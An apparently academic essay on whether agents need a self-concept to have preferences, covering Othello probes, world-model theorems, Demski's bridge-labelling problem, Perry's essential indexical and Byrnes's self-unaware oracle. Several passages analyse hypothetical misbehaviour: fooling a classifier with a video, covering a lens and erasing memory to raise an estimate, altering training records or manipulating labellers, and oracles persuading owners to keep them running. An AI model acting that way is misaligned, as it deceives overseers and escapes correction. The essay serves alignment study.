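In the original study, a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activity, never got its error rate below 20 per cent on the colours of the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the other player ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 99.6 per cent of the time at its best layer, while one for black and white reached only about 75 per cent. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity changed how the network represented a disc, and its predictions changed accordingly.

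"Mine" is the researchers' word for "the same colour as whoever moves next", so it marks which side the network is currently predicting, not what the network takes itself to be. The network plays neither side. It predicts black's move, then white's, then black's again, so an unflipped disc that counts as "mine" at one step counts as "yours" at the next. A human player who thought of certain discs as her own would still think so on her opponent's turn. The network's "mine" is more like Peacocke's "here", a point of reference that doesn't involve a subject.

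If a network always played one colour and its own outputs put discs on the board, its "mine" category would pick out the discs it had placed. Even then, the category might mean only "placed on an odd-numbered turn". To count as part of a self-model, it would have to be connected to other facts about the network, such as the fact that someone could stop it from playing.

Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto networks, specifically the assumption that a network would represent black and white because people do. Assuming that "mine" implies a self would be the same kind of mistake.

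### Good predictions from the wrong states

A probe shows that information about the board is present, and an intervention shows that the network uses it to predict moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks also rely on such information in new tasks. They gave a trained network a few examples of a task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, and looked at how it extended them to new cases. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extend examples in one way rather than another.

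One of their worlds is a line of five positions. The network reads a sequence of left steps, right steps and pauses. "Right" and "right, right, left" end at the same place. The researchers randomly labelled each position 0 or 1, trained the network on some labelled sequences, and tested it on others. A network that bases its labels on position should give the same label to sequences that end in the same place and usually distinguish sequences that end in different places. A separate score measures each tendency, with 1 being perfect.

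A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. On Othello, where the state is the whole board, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 on Othello, so learning to predict moves did not improve either score.

When networks trained to reproduce the board got it wrong, the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks seemed to group boards by which moves they allowed, since that was all they had ever needed to predict.

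Another experiment used planets. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they got a different and nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. For the first sample, it involved the sine of one divided by another sine. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

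These results are compatible with the Othello probes. A network can represent the board and use that representation to predict moves without using it for a different task. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board.

Attaching a preference to a learned state is much like the tasks Vafa and colleagues set, although they didn't study agents. A designer labels some situations as good and relies on the agent to extend the label to others. If the agent groups boards by their legal moves, it will extend the label to other boards with the same legal moves, including ones the designer didn't intend. However, their networks each learned from a single kind of data, and a network with more varied training might have relied more on the board itself.

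### What a capable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can't be good at a wide enough range of goals without having learned how its environment works. The agent in their proof receives a goal, observes its environment and acts. A goal can consist of several steps in order, such as finding an engineer and then alerting her, and n is the largest number of steps the agent can handle. Its failure rate δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so if δ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent would.

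The theorem says that anyone who can see how the agent would act for each goal can work out the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The estimate P̂ is off by at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

For a switch that works with probability 0.9 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate is within 0.14 of the true probability if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and within 0.045 if it can handle goals of 101 steps.

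The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the agent must choose between two goals, that the switch works at most k times in the next 100 presses or that it works more than k times, and must show its choice by its first action. A capable agent chooses the likelier one. As k rises, the agent changes its choice near 90, so we can infer that the switch works about nine times in ten.

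In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error in the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

The result depends on long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover even part of the transition probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at goals it can reach in a single step. The agents in the original lamp example act only once, so they could be of this kind.

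The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and observes everything. There, the input *is* the external state, so the picture and the lamp can't differ. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent with incomplete observations would have to learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds without complete observation. But if the goals concern only inputs, no theorem of this kind could recover the sealed lamp, because programs A and B predict the same inputs and so lead to the same actions.

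Even an agent that observes everything doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous things depends on the other. If nothing ever covers the lens, the lamp and the picture always match, and the agent can achieve every goal about either of them without knowing that the lamp causes the picture. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent has to learn about causes if it must cope with changes to the environment itself, such as a photograph placed over the lens.

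The model that the theorem guarantees covers the environment but not the agent. Actions come from outside the model, as they do in Mennen's programs. The theorem is therefore good evidence that wide competence requires a world model, but it gives no reason to think that the model must include the agent.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues also doesn't settle whether the agent has preferences, since the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. Its response to the goal "light the lamp" doesn't show that it would rather have the lamp lit than unlit. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows about its environment.

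### Teaching an agent to want a bridge

Even if an agent has a good variable for an external state, something must still connect that variable to its choices. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski compares three ways to make that connection. He imagines teaching a system to build bridges by showing it examples.

The trainers could teach a classifier to recognise successful bridge-building from the system's inputs, and use its output to drive the system. This has the same problem as the delusion box, because the system can play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The trainers can include examples with a television in front of the camera and label them as failures, but they can't foresee every trick. The system may also keep learning after they stop training the classifier, and find tricks that the classifier can't detect.

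Demski's second approach instead applies the classifier to a model of the world, which the system first learns with the sole aim of predicting well. The classifier then learns from the trainers' examples which states of the model count as building a bridge. A video of a bridge is not a bridge in the model, so the system might reject even kinds of fakes it has never seen, and for the right reason. If the system later adopts a better model, it can relearn the classifier from the old examples, which is another response to the changes of ontology that concerned de Blanc.

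An informal post, *Half-baked idea*, tries to do without labels. A camera watches a room full of animals, and the designer wants the agent to care about the animals rather than their images. It isn't enough for the agent to look for a model containing objects that move like the shapes in the picture, because the pixels on the camera's screen also move that way. The post suggests preferring the model with the most such objects, since the world has many animals that never appear on camera. The agent would then need to limit the complexity of its models, because otherwise it could invent any number of animals. A commenter adds that the agent might find the required properties in atoms or cells rather than in animals.

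### A hypothesis that fits every label

Demski finds a serious flaw in the second approach, too. The people who label the examples are part of the world, so a good enough model of it will include them. The classifier could therefore learn the concept *situation that people labelled as a bridge when they trained this system* instead of the intended concept, *bridge*.

The labelling concept fits every training label, because the labels define it. If a tired labeller mistakes an aqueduct for a bridge, the labelling concept fits that label and *bridge* doesn't. If nobody makes a mistake, both concepts fit equally well. More examples don't help, because the labelling concept fits whatever labels the trainers give them. To rule it out, the trainers would have to find something they had wrongly labelled as a bridge and also label it as not a bridge. Demski notes that nobody can give an example both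 labels.

Other unwanted concepts are easier to exclude. One reader of the post wonders whether a system that learned the piano in a green room would think the green room is part of playing the piano. A few lessons in a blue room would correct that.

The labelling concept is more complicated than *bridge*, which might seem to count against it. But suppose the trainers label 1,000 examples and get 2 per cent of them wrong. A learner that accounts for the labels with *bridge* and a 2 per cent chance of error has to pay for the errors. If an extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, as it does for AIXI, the price is

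1,000 × (0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98)) ≈ 141 bits

The learner will favour the labelling concept if it takes fewer than 141 extra bits to specify. It might well take fewer, because the model already includes the labellers and their records.

The number of bits needed to specify the labelling concept depends partly on how the agent represents itself. An agent whose model contains no labellers can't form the concept at all. An agent that models labellers but can't refer to its own training would have to pick out the right records by description. If its model contains a million similar sets of records, that takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. An agent that can think of them as *the records I learned from* may need far fewer. A richer self-representation therefore makes some unwanted preferences possible and lets others be expressed in fewer bits, though it also helps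 the agent avoid destroying itself.

It would be rash to conclude that an agent should have no self-representation. The labelling concept is about people and records, and an agent could form it without knowing that the records had anything to do with itself. The reader's green room doesn't involve the agent either.

It is hard to say what an agent with the labelling concept would do, because the situations that the trainers labelled are in the past. It might try to alter the records, or do nothing. One commenter has a related concept in mind, *whatever causes a person to apply the label*. An agent that wanted that would have a reason to manipulate people into applying the label.

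Demski's third approach is to have people judge the hypotheses directly. For example, they could classify imaginary bridges in worlds where nobody labels anything. The intended concept counts these as bridges and the labelling concept doesn't, so their answers would distinguish the two. But people must first understand what the agent is asking about, and Demski regards explaining a learned model in human terms as a large problem of its own.

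### Wanting the lamp and wanting the estimate

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, calls the general difficulty the *pointers problem*. People's values are about things such as bridges and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their models of the world. For an artificial agent to share those values, something in its own model must correspond to those variables, and the values must point to that thing. But the agent's model may divide up the world differently, and some of the variables may correspond to nothing at all, as when someone wants the ghosts in her house to be happy.

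A person can't always check whether she got what she wanted. She might pay a company to send a plaque with her name on it out of the solar system, and an engineer might remove it just before the launch. She wanted the plaque to be sent, so an agent that only made her confident that it had been would have misidentified what she values.

Having a variable that matches what a person means is easily confused with having that variable, and no other, govern the agent's choices. A capable agent may manage the first without help, but it could understand what a person means by happiness and still be indifferent to it.

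The same difference can arise within a single agent. The lamp agent can calculate only with its estimate of whether the lamp is lit, not with the lamp itself. Wanting the lamp to be lit can still lead to a different choice from wanting a high estimate if the agent can affect its own memory. Suppose it can either press the switch, which works with probability 0.9, or cover the lens and erase its memory of having done so. If it covers the lens, it will then see a bright picture, and if it falls back on the frequencies given earlier, it will estimate that the lamp is lit with probability 0.91.

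| Action | Value if the agent wants the lamp lit | Value if it wants a high estimate later |
|---|---|---|
| Press the switch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cover the lens and forget | 0 | 0.91 |

An agent that wants the lamp lit judges both plans by its present model, which predicts that the second plan, covering the lens and forgetting, will leave the lamp off. The agent uses an estimate to make this judgement, but it values the lamp being lit, not the estimate. An agent that wants a high estimate later will narrowly prefer the second plan.

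The first agent has to represent a lamp in order to want it lit. The second has to represent its own future estimate, which is something about itself, unless its designer feeds the estimate back to it as an input, the way AIXI receives its reward.

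## Whether acting on a preference takes a first-person thought

An agent can want a lamp lit and still not press the switch. Some philosophers think a preference leads to action only if the agent also has a thought it would express with "I", or at least with "here" or "now". If they are right, an agent with no concept of itself might have preferences about the world that never lead it to act. On accounts that treat a preference as a disposition to act, it wouldn't have those preferences at all.

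### The shopper with the torn sack

The best-known case comes from the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker on every lap, but Perry couldn't catch up. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the sack in his trolley.

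Perry correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He later came to believe "I am making a mess", which explains why he stopped. "I" is an indexical, because it refers to whoever uses it. Perry calls it essential because the explanation fails if we replace it with another way of referring to him. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain his stopping only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains the indexical. If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, "De Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained his stopping just as well.

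Descriptions have the same defect. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but he would still have needed to believe that *he* was that philosopher. The description might also have been wrong, since he might have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different shop, but "I am making a mess" would still have been true.

Looking at the right person doesn't help either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, so that he sees his own reflection and takes it for the culprit. He points and says, "He is making a mess." He now has a true belief about John Perry, but it makes him walk faster to catch the culprit.

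Perry's solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads each of them to look in their own trolley. But their beliefs differ, because each is about a different person. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

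In another of his examples, a professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it begins at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office. Then he thinks "it starts now" and gets up. Perry also describes a man who wrote a hiking guide. The man wants to leave the wilderness and knows the best route out from Gilmore Lake. He is standing beside Gilmore Lake, but he doesn't move because he isn't sure which lake it is.

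Even before the professor and the hiker have the missing first-person thought, Perry says that the professor wants to attend the meeting and the hiker wants to get out. In the supermarket, Perry was already acting on his wish to tell the shopper about the sugar, and making the mess worse by doing so. These examples are therefore good evidence that acting successfully on a preference sometimes takes a first-person thought, but poor evidence that having the preference does. However, all three men have a concept of themselves, and the professor and the hiker want something for themselves. A fairer test would use a preference that isn't about the agent.

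### Two gods and a valley

David Lewis published a stranger example in the same year, in "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*". Two gods know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and neither could find out by learning more facts about the world, because he already knows them all.

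Lewis concluded that the objects of belief are properties, which believers ascribe to themselves. To believe "I live on the tallest mountain" is to self-ascribe the property of living there. To believe that a lamp is lit is to self-ascribe the property of inhabiting a world in which it is lit, and wanting it lit works the same way. Lewis's theory doesn't require a believer to have a concept of itself, even though it seems to put the self into every preference. In the theory, self-ascription is simply what believing consists in, and the believer isn't part of what it believes.

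Lewis's gods have no particular wishes, so suppose that they care only about the villages in the valley below. A throw of manna feeds 10 villages and a throw of thunderbolts burns down 30. A god who gives probability p to living on the tallest mountain will value a throw at

10 × p − 30 × (1 − p) = 40p − 30

Doing nothing contributes 0, so he should throw only if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.5 a throw is worth −10, so he holds back. His preference is entirely about villages, and it already guides his actions when he doesn't know which mountain he lives on. If he learns that he lives on the tallest one, he starts throwing, though his preference has not changed.

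The god does need the number p, which seems to measure his confidence in a first-person belief. Yet Mennen's agent could have an equivalent number with no first-person concept. Two programs could describe the same valley, mountains and gods, and differ only in where the agent's action enters the simulated world, which is on the tallest mountain in one and on the coldest in the other. The tallest-mountain program's share of their combined weight is p. Lewis's gods would express this uncertainty by asking "Which one am I?", while the agent treats it as uncertainty about what its outputs do.

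### Whether the indexical is essential

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that the first person has any special role in explaining action. They think Perry's cases are ordinary examples of Gottlob Frege's puzzle, in which someone has a belief about a thing under one name but not under another. Lois Lane runs to Superman for help and ignores Clark Kent. Her behaviour changes when she learns that they are the same man, and we can't explain the change if we treat the two names as interchangeable. Neither name is "I", so "I" isn't special just because we can't replace it with another way of referring to the same person.

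Cappelen and Dever also offer explanations of action without any indexicals. François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table, so he ducks. A follower of Perry will say that this explanation works only if he also believes "I am François". Cappelen and Dever reply that an agent has a stock of actions it can perform, and that François's ducking is in François's stock, so he needs no further belief to act on the description.

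Ruth Millikan had rejected the essential indexical much earlier, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argues that when people act, they don't generally have to take into account the relation between an indexical and what it refers to. The relations that matter for action are generally of another kind, such as the distance and direction of a switch someone is reaching for. "I", by contrast, refers to a thinker simply because that thinker is using it. Millikan accepts that people have an inner name for themselves that is specially connected to what they know how to do, but she denies that it is an indexical, because within one mind it always names the same person. Someone could therefore accept her argument and still think that action requires a self-representation.

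In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) explains what he meant by "essential indexical" in 1979 and maintains that, at least in that sense, there are some. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* argues that Perry's response to Cappelen and Dever also works against other philosophers who deny that there are any.

The 1979 paper already contains a good test of the denial. Two lost campers trust the same guidebook and would mark the same sentences in it as true, but they disagree about where they are. If both want to leave, they may well set off in different directions. The stock of actions available to each doesn't explain this, because both can walk up any of the trails in front of them. It explains François's case much better, because a friend across the room could share all his beliefs and wishes about François and still not duck, since she can't make François duck.

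I think Perry is right about agents that can be lost, but Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about agents whose connection to their own actions never changes. A critic of Perry could say that the campers disagree about whether the lake in view is the lake on the map, and that a mental label for the lake in view needn't be indexical. But something has to move that label to a new lake when the camper walks on, and that is much of what Perry wanted the indexical to do.

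### Weather reports without a place

In "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry himself described how a fixed connection can replace a representation. He imagines the people of Z-land, who never leave or talk to anyone elsewhere. They say "it is raining" and have no expression for the place where it rains. Rain always falls somewhere, and their remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, though nothing in the remark or the thought stands for Z-land. Taking an umbrella when they see rain works because the rain they see is the rain that would make them wet. They would need a word for the place only if they began to travel, or to telephone people with different weather.

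A body can play the same part as Z-land. If the same eyes always guide the same hands, a creature can see a switch as within reach without representing whose reach it is. *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (Luke Roelofs, 2017) gives the example of a dog whose trousers are on fire. The dog presumably has no concept of itself, but it will react. A human can also learn about a fire from someone else. If Professor So-and-so is told that Professor So-and-so's trousers are on fire, he won't take them off until he realises that he is Professor So-and-so.

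The agent in the lamp example is more like the dog. It has one camera and one switch, and the output *press* always goes to that switch. It can want the lamp lit, predict that pressing will light it, and press, without anything in its model that identifies which machine it is.

### Where a fixed connection fails

Suppose one program controls two robots, one in the hall and one in the cellar, and receives pictures from both. One picture shows an unlit lamp with a switch beside it. The program has to send *press* to the robot that took the picture, and since that could be either robot, it can't always send the command to the same one. It would be enough for each picture to be labelled with the robot that took it. The program could use the labels "hall robot" and "cellar robot" without ever treating either robot as itself, just as a person with two remote-controlled cars has to know which handset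 works which car but doesn't have to think of either car as themselves.

Another kind of failure occurs if an engineer crosses the cables between two machines, so that each one's commands go to the robot in the other's room. A machine with no representation of the cable will keep pressing and never find out why its lamp stays dark. If it can represent the cable, it can work out from a few failures that the cable is crossed, much as the confused agent worked out that a photograph doesn't light a lamp. It doesn't need a concept of itself to do this.

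Copies are a harder case. Suppose twenty identical machines with identical maps of a warehouse all receive the message "the machine in bay 4 must turn off its heater". Each understands the message and may want what its sender wants, but none can act on it correctly without some way of telling whether it is in bay 4. The hiker with his guidebook has the same problem, as do the two copies of a program that receive different inputs.

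An engineer could solve even this problem simply, by storing a number in each machine along with a rule to obey only messages that carry that number. Network cards already do this. A card compares the address on each packet of data with an address in its own memory and normally discards packets meant for other cards. Perry could not make such a comparison in the supermarket, because nothing in the sugar trail identified him as its source. The card's comparison serves the same function as the thought "that is for me", yet few people would credit a network card with a concept of itself.

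The stored number is reliable only if it is matched to the right machine. If a technician copies one machine's memory onto another, both will respond to the same number. If someone moves a machine from bay 4 to bay 5 without updating its memory, it will turn off the wrong heater. To detect such mistakes, the machine would have to compare the number with other evidence about where it is, which requires something closer to self-location. Evans thought any thinker with the idea of an objective world must have that ability. The warehouse example supports a more modest claim, that the ability is useful because it lets an agent use more of what it knows.

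### "We" in place of "I"

Roelofs argues that even some reflective, adult-like agents don't need the singular "I", because "we" would be enough for them. His example is Alfie and Bettie, a couple living about a century from now who want to become "hyper-married". They plan to think only in terms of the pair, and to treat their two bodies roughly as other people treat their limbs.

The obvious difficulty is action. Suppose Bettie concludes that "we" should take off the burning trousers, but Alfie is the one wearing them. If she could act only through her own body, her conclusion would achieve nothing. She can't decide to shout to Alfie either, because that would require knowing that she is Bettie. Roelofs answers that her decision must move Alfie's body directly, without any deliberation about how to do it. He calls this relation *motor vulnerability* and suggests that implants joining the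 two brains could produce it.

Roelofs also considers an argument by Tyler Burge that people need "I" to understand their own reasoning. When I see a mistake in my own beliefs, I change my mind, but I have to persuade someone else to change theirs. "I" marks the cases where no persuasion is needed. Alfie and Bettie could use "we" for this if the implants gave each of them automatic access to the other's evidence and let each revise the other's beliefs by appealing directly to the other's reason. If Bettie thought "we don't need bread" and Alfie had better information, it could correct her belief at once, and her new conclusion could send Alfie's body to the bread aisle.

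People may also need "I" to know which reasons apply to them. Someone who cares especially about his own welfare must know whose welfare is his own. Roelofs thinks a very close relationship, with the right mutual promises, might remove this need. He notes that the need never arises on an impartial theory such as classical utilitarianism, which gives everyone the same ultimate reasons. Similarly, an agent that wants only that a lamp be lit doesn't have to know who it is to know what it has reason to bring about.

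One objection is that the hyper-married couple would stop being two agents. The philosopher Carol Rovane thinks that having one point of view from which to reason and act makes something a single agent. By that standard, Alfie and Bettie have become one agent with two bodies, and their "we" is really an "I". Roelofs replies that the pair can be an agent while its members remain agents too. When one of them says "we", the individual is referring to a group they belong to, while the group is using the word as "I". This reply depends on the claim that one thought can have two thinkers, which Roelofs assumes here and defends elsewhere.

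If the objection succeeds, the example no longer shows that reflective agents can do without "I", and even if it fails, the agents still have a first-person concept, "we". Roelofs credits a more radical claim to Derek Parfit, who argued in 1999 that there could be rational agents who had no first-person concepts and thought only of streams of experiences and actions. Whether or not the objection succeeds, the example is useful because it shows that Bettie doesn't need to know which body is hers when the implants send her conclusions to the right one.

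### Desires that seem to come from outside

The philosopher Adrian Piper argues for a much stronger requirement in *Reason in the Structure of the Self*. Piper imagines an agent who lacks even an implicit concept of herself as the subject of her experiences. The agent might have concepts of the things she experiences, such as a bright red object, and think that the experience is occurring, but not that it is occurring to anyone. Or she might also have concepts of surprise and desire, and feel these states happen to her without regarding them as hers. Desire would then seem like an alien force that propels her.

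Piper holds that people need to understand their experiences as produced jointly by the things they experience and their own nature. An agent who couldn't do that couldn't recognise herself as partly responsible for what her experiences are like. Piper concludes that such an agent would lack something necessary for "motivationally effective agency".

The need to see experience as a joint product is close to Evans's requirement, but Piper draws a conclusion about motivation. The chapter's examples don't support that conclusion if effective agency just means that desires lead to action. Piper mentions compulsive gambling as something many people feel powerless over and detached from. A gambler who feels this way still places the bet, so his desire is effective even though he lacks the sense that he is in charge.

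Piper may well mean something more demanding by agency, since a footnote cites Joel Feinberg's essay "The Idea of a Free Man" as an influence on these paragraphs. On that reading, an agent that never regards its desires as its own can't endorse them or take responsibility for them, so it isn't free in the way people hope to be. That is plausible, but such an agent could still want a lamp lit and light it. The rats that stopped pressing a lever for a food they had come to dislike adjusted their behaviour to what they wanted, and we needn't suppose that they endorsed their desires.

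### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

In 2019 Steven Byrnes proposed using the lack of a self-concept in the design of an oracle, which in AI safety means a system that only answers questions. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns a detailed model of the world by predicting missing pieces of data from the internet, but gives the machine it runs on no special status in that model. If that machine is a supercomputer in Mexico, the system may learn from news reports that an AI project is running on it, but will not conclude that the project is "me".

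Operators looking for a cancer treatment would have the system search for the least improbable story in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years. The system would write the story to disk and stop, without representing that it had written anything. Byrnes expected that such a system couldn't want to survive, copy itself, or deceive or manipulate its users, because it wouldn't know that it was a physical thing that could do these things.

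In the discussion, Byrnes said that to affect the world on purpose, a system must know what it is doing, for example that it has written a 0 into a certain register, and what follows, for example that a programmer will read the register and react. One commenter suggested removing all traces of the system's effects from its data, but doubted that anyone could manage it. He had worked for a company whose anonymised customer records met the legal standard, but staff later found that they could still narrow down any customer's identity to within three people. Byrnes preferred to block the system's knowledge of its own operations.

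Another commenter doubted that anyone knows how to do this. People predict the world better when they know that they affect it, so a system that searches for the best predictor may find one with a self-model. Byrnes conceded part of this. He had used Solomonoff induction as an example of a self-unaware system, but later added that the method selects a predictive program, and it isn't obvious that this program will be self-unaware.

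A system can also act as if it wanted to survive without knowing that it exists. Evolution had no awareness of what it was doing, yet it produced countless organisms that preserve themselves. Similarly, if some oracles happen to give answers that persuade their owners to keep them running, those oracles will outlast the others. Byrnes replied that this kind of trial and error is much less dangerous than foresight. The commenter who had brought up evolution then described a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros. By chance it finds a security hole, then the network, and eventually it floods every communication channel on Earth. He admitted that the story involved a lot of luck.

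Byrnes soon replaced the proposal with another, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about the direction. His account of what the oracle lacks is still useful because it shows how little self-representation foresight needs. He counts a traditional reinforcement-learning agent as self-aware simply because its model has a special concept of its own actions. Mennen's agent would count too, since its programs take its actions as input. By this standard, any agent that chooses outputs by predicting their effects is self-aware, because its model must represent the choice. But the model can represent the choice as a variable with two values, *press* and *cover*, without representing what sort of thing is choosing.

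A designer could add to the oracle a utility function that counts people cured of cancer. The oracle could then rank possible futures. Whether that ranking amounts to a preference depends on the account of preference, as it does for someone who hopes for good weather at a wedding. The oracle still couldn't base its choice of answer on the cures that would follow. To do that, it would need to represent its answers as causes, and Byrnes expected a self-unaware system to begin modeling itself as soon as it was turned into an agent.
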